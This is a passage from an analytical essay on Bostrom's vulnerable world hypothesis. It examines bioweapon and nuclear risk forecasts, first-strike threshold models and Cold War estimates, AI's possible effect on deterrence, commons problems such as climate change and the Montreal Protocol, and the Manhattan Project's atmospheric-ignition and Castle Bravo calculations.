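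One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and claimed that huge numbers of nuclear weapons were left unguarded after the Soviet Union collapsed. Theft could give a group a weapon it could not afford to build. But according to Bostrom, no terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon, so this history is better evidence that stealing and keeping one is hard than that it is easy.

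Disease is a more serious problem for the argument from cost. A bomb's damage is limited by its size, but a germ that spreads by itself can reach people far from whoever released it. Sotos points to a pandemic in the late 1970s that came from an organism preserved in a laboratory. Sotos does not present it as an attack, and it fell far short of Bostrom's threshold, but it suggests that a few people can make others ill all over the world.

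A defender of the hypothesis can also say that a black ball need not be part of any trend. In the "easy nukes" world, a chart of individual lethality would have looked ordinary until the year someone discovered the easy way to make a nuclear bomb. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a trend as proof of safety. But it also means that people who think the danger is already rising need data and cannot cite the hypothesis instead, so Hanson's objection stands on that point.

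### What forecasters expect

In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters (people who have been unusually good at predicting events) and 80 experts considered the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biology was the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a more detailed survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do this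 until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025. The survey also came before scientists used AI to help produce the novel viruses discussed in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026).

Annual risks of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent, if they stayed constant for a century, would produce cumulative risks of about 26 and 78 per cent. But an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is about 12,000 times smaller than civilizational devastation, and the survey does not show how many of the epidemics would be vastly worse. Nobody can check the forecasts against experience. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that such estimates remain structured expert judgement because the attacks have never happened.

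The most recent study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that more than 10 per cent of humanity would die within a five-year period, a threshold much closer to Bostrom's. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects a 15 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, equivalent to a steady risk of about 0.2 per cent a year. This estimate covers all causes, including wars and natural pandemics as well as attacks by small groups.

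A 15 per cent chance is far from "extremely likely", but the experts were predicting what will happen by 2100, including any action that governments take in time. Bostrom's hypothesis has no deadline, and it concerns what would happen if governments never became much better at preventing attacks.

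## Type-2a: testing whether powerful actors have reason to strike or take the risk

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors, usually states, that have ordinary reasons to attack or to take a risk, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike". This type of vulnerability does not depend on the apocalyptic residual.

### The fear of being second

A *counterforce* strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A country has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its weapons would survive such an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Nikita Lalwani, who has studied how AI could affect nuclear deterrence, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a first strike would be "suicidal" as long as both sides have this capability.

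Without it, fear alone could start a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps for the same reason. States face a similar problem, called *crisis instability*, when a confrontation gives each side a reason to attack before the other does.

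Schelling points out that in a Western gunfight, either man can kill the other, so it is better to shoot first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first.

### A threshold for striking

Suppose that being struck would cost a government D and that striking first would cost it s, both measured against peace. If the government thinks the other side will attack with probability p, waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Striking first therefore looks better once

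p > s/D

Let D be 100. If the enemy could certainly retaliate, s might be 90, and a government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming for a strike to make sense. If a first strike were nearly safe, s might be 5, and a suspicion of just over 5 per cent would be enough. A false alarm or a misread military exercise could easily cause that much suspicion.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". He used it to show that a new weapon can seem to strengthen deterrence while making war more likely. In his example, the United States puts slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them, so they hardly raise the Soviet Union's s. But they would do great damage if the Americans fired first, so they raise its D. If s stayed at 30 while D rose from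 100 to 150, the Soviet threshold would fall from 30 to 20 per cent. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, which would raise p.

The formula assumes that striking first brings the same loss whether or not the enemy is about to attack. If the loss rises to t when an attack is imminent, the threshold becomes s/(s + D − t). With s at 5, D at 100 and t at 50, the threshold is about 9 per cent instead of 5.

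Each side also has to consider the other's threshold. Suppose both have a threshold of 5 per cent, and both know that each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking through madness or accident. Then neither should strike. If the chance for one side rises to 6 per cent, its rival does better by striking. The first side can foresee this, so it wants to strike too, and a 6 per cent risk becomes a certain war. Schelling found that fear works in this all-or-nothing way between calculating players who know the odds, but that it can build up gradually between nervous players, because each makes the other more nervous.

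He concluded that a country may be safer if it visibly gives up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pays to improve its enemy's warning system.

The threshold depends largely on technology, but p also depends on politics. Bostrom says the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### What moves the threshold

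Bostrom imagines several ways in which the technology of nuclear war could have been worse. All of them lower the threshold.

| Change | Effect on the attacker's costs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines are easy to track | Fewer weapons survive to retaliate, so s falls | Lower |
| Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so each explosion destroys others over a wider area | Fewer weapons survive to retaliate, so s falls | Lower |
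| Nobody can detect missile launches | The victim cannot fire before the missiles land, so s falls | Lower |
| Conquest brings large economic gains | The gains offset s | Lower, possibly below zero |

If conquest brings a gain of g, the threshold becomes (s − g)/D. With secure retaliation, a gain of 10 lowers the threshold only from 90 to 80 per cent. With a safe first strike, the same gain makes the threshold negative, so attacking would be worthwhile even for a government that had no fear of being attacked. Some scholars believe conquest has become much less profitable in post-industrial economies, and that this has helped to keep the peace. Bostrom suggests conquest could become profitable again if new manufacturing or energy technology made physical resources more valuable, or if population growth made farmland scarce.

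A country that can detect incoming missiles can fire its own before they arrive, a policy called launch on warning. This keeps s high even if the country's weapons are vulnerable, but its leaders have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Undetectable launches would remove the risk of misreading such an alarm, but they would make a surprise attack far more tempting.

Larger arsenals can increase the number of missiles needed for a successful first strike. Schelling supposes that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the other side's, and that a country needs about 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If the country starts with 200, the attacker needs a little over 200 to bring it below that level. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Reducing both arsenals could therefore make a first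 strike easier.

Leaders decide whether to strike based on the consequences they expect, which may differ from the real ones. Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, in which smoke from nuclear explosions would block sunlight and cause crops to fail around the world. If a large first strike would cause nuclear winter, it is never safe for the attacker, but a government that does not expect nuclear winter might still launch one.

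### How dangerous was the Cold War?

Strategists widely believe that nuclear deterrence became stable in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces. Before then, according to Bostrom, American war plans put much more emphasis on a pre-emptive strike in any crisis. People still dispute whether the world got through the Cold War by luck.

President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put it at 1 per cent. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gives both men equal weight, which yields 21.3 per cent, and then uses Bayes's theorem to account for the peaceful outcome, which lowers the figure to 11.5 per cent. He assumes that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as Cuba, and arrives at a 14.3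 per cent chance that some crisis would have led to a deliberate nuclear war.

He estimates the risk from accidents and false alarms at 34.9 per cent. In 1979, a computer exercise made American analysts think they were seeing a massive Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles because sunlight had triggered its satellite sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. He later explained that it made no sense for the United States to attack with only five missiles.

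Lundgren counts the Petrov incident as the only time the system mistook a mishap for an attack. Without it, his estimate of the risk from mishaps falls from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent. More than half of that estimate depends on one incident, which could equally be evidence that sensible people tend to catch such errors.

Lundgren puts the overall chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 44.3 per cent, counting only the crises and mishaps that actually happened. His estimate rises to 60.9 per cent when he allows for the chance that there could have been more of them, or a conventional world war that turned nuclear. Bostrom cites him as finding that the superpowers were less likely than not to avoid nuclear war. This is true only of the higher estimate, since the lower one gives them about a 56 per cent chance of avoiding it.

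Both figures depend on many guesses, such as a 30 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would have started a war if Petrov had not called the alarm false. When Lundgren changes all his main assumptions by a factor of two, the higher estimate falls to 16.4 per cent if the changes are optimistic and rises to 94.7 per cent if they are pessimistic. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that there is no way to decide between subjective estimates like Kennedy's and Bundy's.

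Bostrom reports that the international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. The optimists' best argument is that leaders can be deterred by retaliation without being certain it would come. The long peace is also evidence for their view, but not strong evidence. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought it equally likely that the Cold War would carry a 1 per cent or a 60 per cent risk of nuclear war. Peace had a 99 per cent chance of lasting under the lower estimate and a 40 per cent chance under the higher one, so learning that it had lasted should raise that person's confidence in the lower estimate from 50 to about 71 per cent.

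The dispute matters because the real Cold War was much less dangerous than the "safe first strike" scenario would be. Lundgren's higher estimate works out to about 2.1 per cent a year, or an 88 per cent chance of nuclear war over a century. His most optimistic assumptions give about 33 per cent. If the higher figure is right, nuclear weapons may have come close to being a Type-2a vulnerability even with secure second-strike forces. But not every nuclear war would count as civilizational devastation. Lundgren considers death tolls of 300 million without nuclear winter and 3 billion with it, and only the second exceeds Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion.

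### Are second-strike forces becoming easier to destroy?

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (for example, in reinforced silos), hiding them and having many of them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that all three methods are getting weaker. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Better satellites, drones and ground sensors were making mobile missiles easier to find, and the superpowers had far fewer weapons than during the Cold War.

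Accuracy improved greatly between 1985 and 2017. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, an average of 182 would survive at the 1985 rate and 20 at the 2017 rate. With two warheads per silo and independent misses, the averages would be about 166 and 2.

Two works published in 2025 extend the argument to AI. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-based intelligence gathering could make missiles and submarines much easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could quickly disable the systems that commanders need to order retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, and of missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A Fakti article notes that the United States would have the most to lose from a transparent ocean, since it keeps a much larger share of its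 warheads on submarines than Russia or China does.

A completely successful strike still looks extremely hard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* calls it nearly impossible today, partly because no attacker knows where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are. Finding most of them would not be enough. In the example with two accurate warheads for each silo, each missile has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving, but there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 survives. If losing one city is unacceptable, s remains high. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* explains that this is why some optimists think even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent.

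Hiding may keep pace with finding even as sensors improve. In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, critics complained that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in the two. Networked sensors may be open to electronic attack, and anti-satellite weapons will improve too. The 2025 papers do not answer this objection because they are mostly about what AI might make possible.

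People have also overestimated this danger before. In the late 1970s, many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles on the ground. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that some experts thought a nuclear attack was too uncertain for the Soviet Union to exploit any such advantage. The fear nevertheless helped justify new American weapons, including the submarine-launched Trident II missile. But submarines have been less safe than most people thought. Lieber and Press write that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The United States did not attack, which is some evidence that leaders need more than a technical opportunity, although the Soviet Union also had other nuclear forces.

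Lieber and Press expect that the most powerful countries can keep their forces secure, but that weaker ones will struggle to do so. A first strike on a small arsenal would be easier, but is less likely to kill 1.2 billion people. Greater accuracy lets attackers use smaller nuclear weapons, or even conventional ones, against some targets. A disarming strike that killed few people would not be civilizational devastation, even if it greatly changed the balance of power. The greater danger is a large strike that its planners wrongly believe is safe.

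Vulnerable forces can also cause a war that nobody planned. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a state worried about its second-strike capability might adopt launch on warning. Using his model, Lundgren estimates that the risk of nuclear war from accidents and false alarms during the Cold War would have been 18 per cent if neither superpower had ever felt pressure to launch on warning, and 70.7 per cent if they had felt it throughout.

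Some strategists would go further and automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes their argument that hypersonic missiles and other new weapons leave too little time for people to respond. Automation might make a first strike less attractive by raising s, but it would also remove the human judgement that Petrov exercised.

### Gambles whose losses fall on everyone

In the second form of Type-2a, somebody gains by risking a disaster that nobody wants, as with the bomb test that might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom calls the danger to others a *risk externality*. Another of his examples is a company or state that launches a superintelligent AI before it is safe because a rival might do so first.

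Suppose a gamble would bring a country a benefit of 2 units, but failure would cause the world a loss of 1,000. Counting everyone's losses, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of failure is below 0.2 per cent. But if the country would suffer only 4 per cent of that loss, or 40 units, a government that cared only about its own people would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent.

Competition makes restraint even less attractive. If five countries each take a separate gamble with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9 per cent. A country that drops out gives up all the benefit of its own gamble but lowers that chance only to about 3.9 per cent. Bostrom doubts that appeals for voluntary caution would work in such cases.

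A single gamble with a 1 per cent risk of devastation does not make devastation "extremely likely". It would take about 230 such gambles to bring the total risk to 90 per cent. Risk externalities therefore support the vulnerable world hypothesis only if some gambles are much more dangerous than this or if governments and companies keep taking them.

Nuclear deterrence was a repeated gamble of this kind. The nuclear powers hoped to avoid another conventional world war, but a nuclear winter would have starved people in countries that had no say. Lundgren estimates that, on average, nuclear weapons would prevent 1.26 conventional world wars and cause 0.61 nuclear wars over 66 years. He considers this a bad trade because a nuclear war could easily be more than five times as destructive as a conventional one, or more than fifty times with nuclear winter.

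### Rulers who turn on their own people

Bostrom's special case of Type-2a, in which several regimes devastate their own populations, also depends on incentives. Killing a large part of the population would usually hurt a ruler today, because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Bostrom imagines an AI police force that could suppress any revolt and robots that could replace the dead workers. But he thinks the same technology would often weaken the motive for mass killing. A ruler with such a police force could stay in power without killing large numbers of people, and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living for a smaller share of national income.

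## Type-2b: testing whether many small harms add up to devastation

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage for their own benefit, and the total is devastating. None of them has to be powerful or hostile. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive a car or chop down a few trees did so. The motive has to be one that a large part of humanity shares, such as money or convenience.

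### A saving of 1 per cent

Bostrom imagines a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income. If half the world's population takes it, the side effects devastate civilization.

Suppose X is 1 per cent. World output is about $15,400 for each of 8.2 billion people, so the average person would save about $154. If the devastation only just met Bostrom's economic threshold, with output falling by half for ten years, the average person would lose about $77,000. Almost everyone would therefore be better off if nobody took the action.

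One person's restraint makes a difference only if the number of other people taking the action is exactly one short of half the population. Someone with no idea how many others will take it might put the chance of that at 1 in 8.2 billion. One 8.2-billionth of $77,000 is about a thousandth of a cent, far less than the $154 the person would give up by holding back. Someone who expects 80 per cent of people to take the action has even less reason to hold back, because the devastation would happen anyway.

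Self-interest therefore favors the action even if X is tiny, and only concern for other people counts against it. The expected benefit of one person's restraint to the whole world is about $77,000, or 500 times the sacrifice. If w is how much a person cares about a stranger's dollar compared with their own, that person will refuse to take the action when

X < 5w

The 5 is the number of years' income each person would lose in a devastation. To turn down a saving of 1 per cent, someone would have to care about strangers at least one five-hundredth as much as about themselves.

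Bostrom thinks that an X of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the population. He bases this on how little most people give to global charity, but adds that people may be willing to give up much more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to help prevent one. Charitable giving measures only the willingness to help, so the 1 per cent is a guess, and the true figure could be several times higher.

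If people became twice as altruistic, w would double, and the saving needed to tempt half of them might rise from 1 to 2 per cent of their income. That would prevent devastation only if the action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent. If it saved them 3 per cent, at least half would still take the action.

How much this would reduce the overall risk depends on how tempting future technologies are. Suppose the dangerous ones offer savings of between 1 and 100 per cent, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The band from 1 to 2 per cent then covers about 15 per cent of cases, or about 30 per cent if the savings never exceed 10 per cent. Doubling altruism would therefore reduce the risk somewhat, but Bostrom expects it to be difficult because advertisers, religions, social movements and schools already compete to shape what people want. He also notes that a smaller change might help indirectly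 by making people more willing to support strong governance.

Penalties are a more practical answer. If violators have a one in ten chance of being caught, a $2,000 fine costs them $200 on average, more than the $154 saving. But each government may prefer to let its own citizens keep the savings while other countries make the sacrifice.

### "Worse global warming"

Bostrom's main example of a Type-2b vulnerability is a world where several facts about climate and energy are less favorable than in ours.

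| What changes | In "worse global warming" | Why it makes devastation more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Several times higher | The same emissions do far more damage |
| Fossil fuels | More abundant and cheaper to extract | People gain more by burning them |
| Clean energy | More expensive and harder to develop | People give up more by switching |
| Timing | Little noticeable harm at first, then a sudden jump in temperature | Governments act too late |
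| Geoengineering | Not feasible | Nobody can cool the planet afterwards |

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet warms in response to a given change, such as a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In Bostrom's example, higher sensitivity alone causes the 15 or 20°C of warming. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. Bostrom suggests that global warming might not threaten civilization unless geoengineering was impossible.

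Bostrom contrasts this scenario with real climate change, which is milder. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fulfil their latest pledges. UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Actual warming could be higher than projected, but 15°C is more than five times the current-policy projection. Warming of 2.8°C could do enormous harm without reaching Bostrom's threshold.

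Governments' slow progress on real climate change is still useful evidence of how they handle this kind of problem. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Keeping the overshoot of the 1.5°C limit as small as possible would require a cut of 45 per cent by 2035, but countries' pledges add up to only 11 to 15 per cent. Emissions growth has slowed, though, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016.

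Governments would probably try much harder to prevent 15°C of warming if they could see it coming. But in Bostrom's scenario the harm stays hidden at first, and cutting emissions costs more than it does in reality.

### "Runaway mob"

Type-2b vulnerabilities can take forms other than pollution. The systemic fragility that Manheim describes and a gradual loss of human influence to AI could both qualify. Bostrom's own example is the "runaway mob", which people join because it kills those who refuse. If a mob of 1,000 people doubled every month, it would have about 4 million members after a year and could include everyone on Earth within two years.

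This temptation is much harder to resist than a saving of 1 per cent. It also grows as more people give in, whereas a driver's reasons for driving depend little on how many others drive. If nearly everyone joined the mob quickly, it might kill too few people to reach Bostrom's threshold, although the economy could still collapse.

Joining a mob is safer than staying out only if people have more to fear from the mob than from the police. That is rarely true while a mob is small, so the police can usually stop it early. Bostrom worries that a new technology could change this, perhaps a clever system of cryptography and financial incentives that lets criminal organizations grow much larger or do much more damage. Many states already struggle to control organized crime, but this is weak evidence that a gang could take over the world.

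### How governments protected the ozone layer

Bostrom admits that his "worse global warming" scenario has a scientific problem. In the Cambrian period, more than 485 million years ago, the atmosphere contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. If the climate were as sensitive as it is in this scenario, complex life might never have evolved. He therefore suggests a more realistic version involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that are also powerful greenhouse gases. In this version, CFCs are useful on a far greater scale than they really were, and they have a dramatic but delayed effect on the climate.

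CFCs, once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit production of ozone-depleting chemicals. It has since stopped 99 per cent of that production, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

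The ozone layer is recovering. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists a new full report for release at the end of this year. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026).

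Governments achieved this without leaving the semi-anarchic default condition. They had several advantages that they might not have with another technology.

The most important factor was that billions of people used CFCs but few companies made them. According to the law course notes *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*, only a limited number of factories could produce CFCs in the late 1980s, so it was possible to monitor their output. Governments therefore did not have to monitor everyone who owned a refrigerator.

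Substitutes also made the treaty much cheaper to accept. Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all major producers, at first opposed regulation. Replacements were not readily available for every use, but the American chemical company DuPont was well placed to sell them and came to support a phase-out. In Bostrom's terms, substitutes reduced X, and a ban could even be profitable for DuPont.

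The treaty gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that stayed outside it. A country that refused could not benefit from everyone else's restraint without losing some of that trade. Poorer members could also get financial help. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the treaty initially, but they included all the major producers. Every country had joined by 2009.

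The harm was also visible, at least to scientists, who reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Public alarm may not have driven the treaty. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88, after the United States had signed the treaty, in which ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. Good measurements and a few convinced governments may matter more than widespread fear.

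Even with these advantages, countries were still tempted to hold out. The *LAWS666* notes describe a later dispute over methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting chemical. Some countries said they were making good progress on replacements but felt they would be at a competitive disadvantage if others obtained exemptions and kept using methyl bromide.

The success of the Montreal Protocol is good evidence that slight harms by many people need not add up to disaster. It is weaker evidence about a Type-2b vulnerability, which by definition leads to devastation if the default condition persists. Greenhouse gases already lack one of the main advantages of the ozone case, since they come from farms, power stations, vehicles and factories in every country. In the "worse global warming" scenario, good substitutes and early warning would be missing too.

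### Can people share the planet as villages share a pasture?

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will each add animals until they ruin it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that this often does not happen. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for long periods, in some cases centuries, without private ownership or central government control.

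In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule written in 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter. This limited the herd, and neighbors could easily check whether someone had broken the rule. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took somebody else's spot was likely to meet its rightful user.

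Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements had much in common. It was clear who could use the resource, and the users helped make the rules. The users, or people answerable to them, watched for cheating, and penalties started small. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries where users never agreed on limits. Her cases show that cooperation without a central authority is possible and help explain when it works, but they don't show how often it would work in a random sample of shared resources.

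Applying this to the whole planet is difficult for several reasons. The communities Ostrom studied in the book had between 50 and 15,000 members, and humanity is more than 500,000 times larger than the largest. Nobody can keep a country from using the atmosphere the way villagers can keep outsiders off a pasture. Villagers can also see each other's cows, but carbon dioxide is invisible, and one country's emissions mix with everyone else's.

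The comparison is more favorable if the members are governments rather than individuals. There are only about 200 governments, and a few large ones could make a big difference, as the major producers did with CFCs. But each government would have to control emissions in its own country and might have little reason to. Bostrom's answer is an institution that could compel every state to do its part.

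Ostrom preferred a "polycentric" approach, in which cities, regions, companies and countries act without waiting for a single global agreement. In a 2009 paper on climate change, she argued that cutting emissions often brings local benefits as well. A city that burns less coal has cleaner air even if no other city does the same. Where such benefits are large enough, people no longer gain by polluting, and the problem stops being a Type-2b vulnerability. Local benefits would be less likely to cover the cost of cutting emissions in the "worse global warming" scenario, where clean energy is much more expensive.

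Time is another obstacle. The fishers of Alanya took more than a decade of trial and error to settle on their system, and they could survive a few bad seasons while they experimented. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that people have only one globe to experiment with. If the damage stayed hidden until temperatures suddenly rose, people might not learn that their rules were too weak until it was too late to change them.

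## Type-0: testing for a hidden danger that no one intends

In a Type-0 vulnerability, people accidentally devastate civilization with a technology whose danger they overlooked. This has never happened, so the best evidence comes from a few occasions when physicists had to work out beforehand whether an experiment could destroy the world, and from a bomb test for which they got a related calculation badly wrong.

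### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that a nuclear explosion would make the surrounding air hotter than anything in the Earth's history. If the nitrogen that makes up most of the air became hot enough to fuse, it would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in the oceans might also fuse. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

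Hans Bethe, a leading expert on fusion, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had no experimental proof of safety before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945 (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview that he had worried only that the bomb might fizzle, because he had helped design its initiator (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

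Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the test. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Fusion adds energy, but the fast-moving nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them.

The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible. The energy losses still always exceeded the gains. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb could get the air that hot, because it would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of 57 meters, which would take at least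 a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. Real nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees.

Still, the report concluded only that a self-sustaining reaction was not "likely", and it mentioned a "distant" possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, the three physicists called for more work. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion reactions, although nobody told them directly why the data mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the report had assumed.

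The claim that the Manhattan Project accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than that, and that it turned out to be slightly lower. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations.

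Bethe was right about the physics, but anyone deciding in 1945 whether to go ahead also needed to know how likely it was that the physicists had made a mistake. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises them for taking the danger seriously but points out that they checked it under poor conditions, because secrecy ruled out external review and they wanted their country to have the bomb.

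### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Bostrom, the designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons and were confident that it would be between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and most of the rest was lithium-7. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion. But neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* describes. The fallout covered 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's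 *66 years ago*. It irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Ord thinks this mistake about the bomb's yield should lower our confidence in the earlier calculation about atmospheric ignition. By 1954, the scientists knew more about fusion, and they had spent much longer on the yield than on ignition. If a major error in a calculation could end the world, we should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of one, but the scientists made a major error in a fairly similar situation.

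The comparison is a little unfair, because the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas the ignition report deliberately overestimated the danger wherever possible, so a small error would not have mattered. But overestimating helps only with reactions that are taken into account, and the designers of Castle Bravo had wrongly dismissed one. Wiescher and Langanke note that the ignition report also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen into carbon-14. This reaction cannot set the air on fire, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

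### Bad luck or a failure to coordinate?

Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and in which this was as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7. In this scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", life on land and in the sea would have ended in 1945.

Whether the risk of igniting the atmosphere is a Type-0 vulnerability depends on what the people in charge believed. Suppose they had calculated a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Hitler would get a nuclear monopoly if they didn't. That rivalry would make it a Type-2a vulnerability.

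Suppose they had wrongly calculated that the risk was zero. A treaty against tests that might ignite the atmosphere would not have helped, because nobody would have thought it applied to their test. The disaster would then be bad luck, which makes it Type-0.

The real Trinity test is harder to classify. Germany had surrendered two months earlier and the physicists thought igniting the atmosphere was impossible, so a disaster would have resulted mainly from a miscalculation. But governments that could reliably coordinate might never have built nuclear weapons. Bostrom therefore prefers "surprising strangelets" as an example of Type-0, because even a united world might want to run particle physics experiments.

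### Particle accelerators

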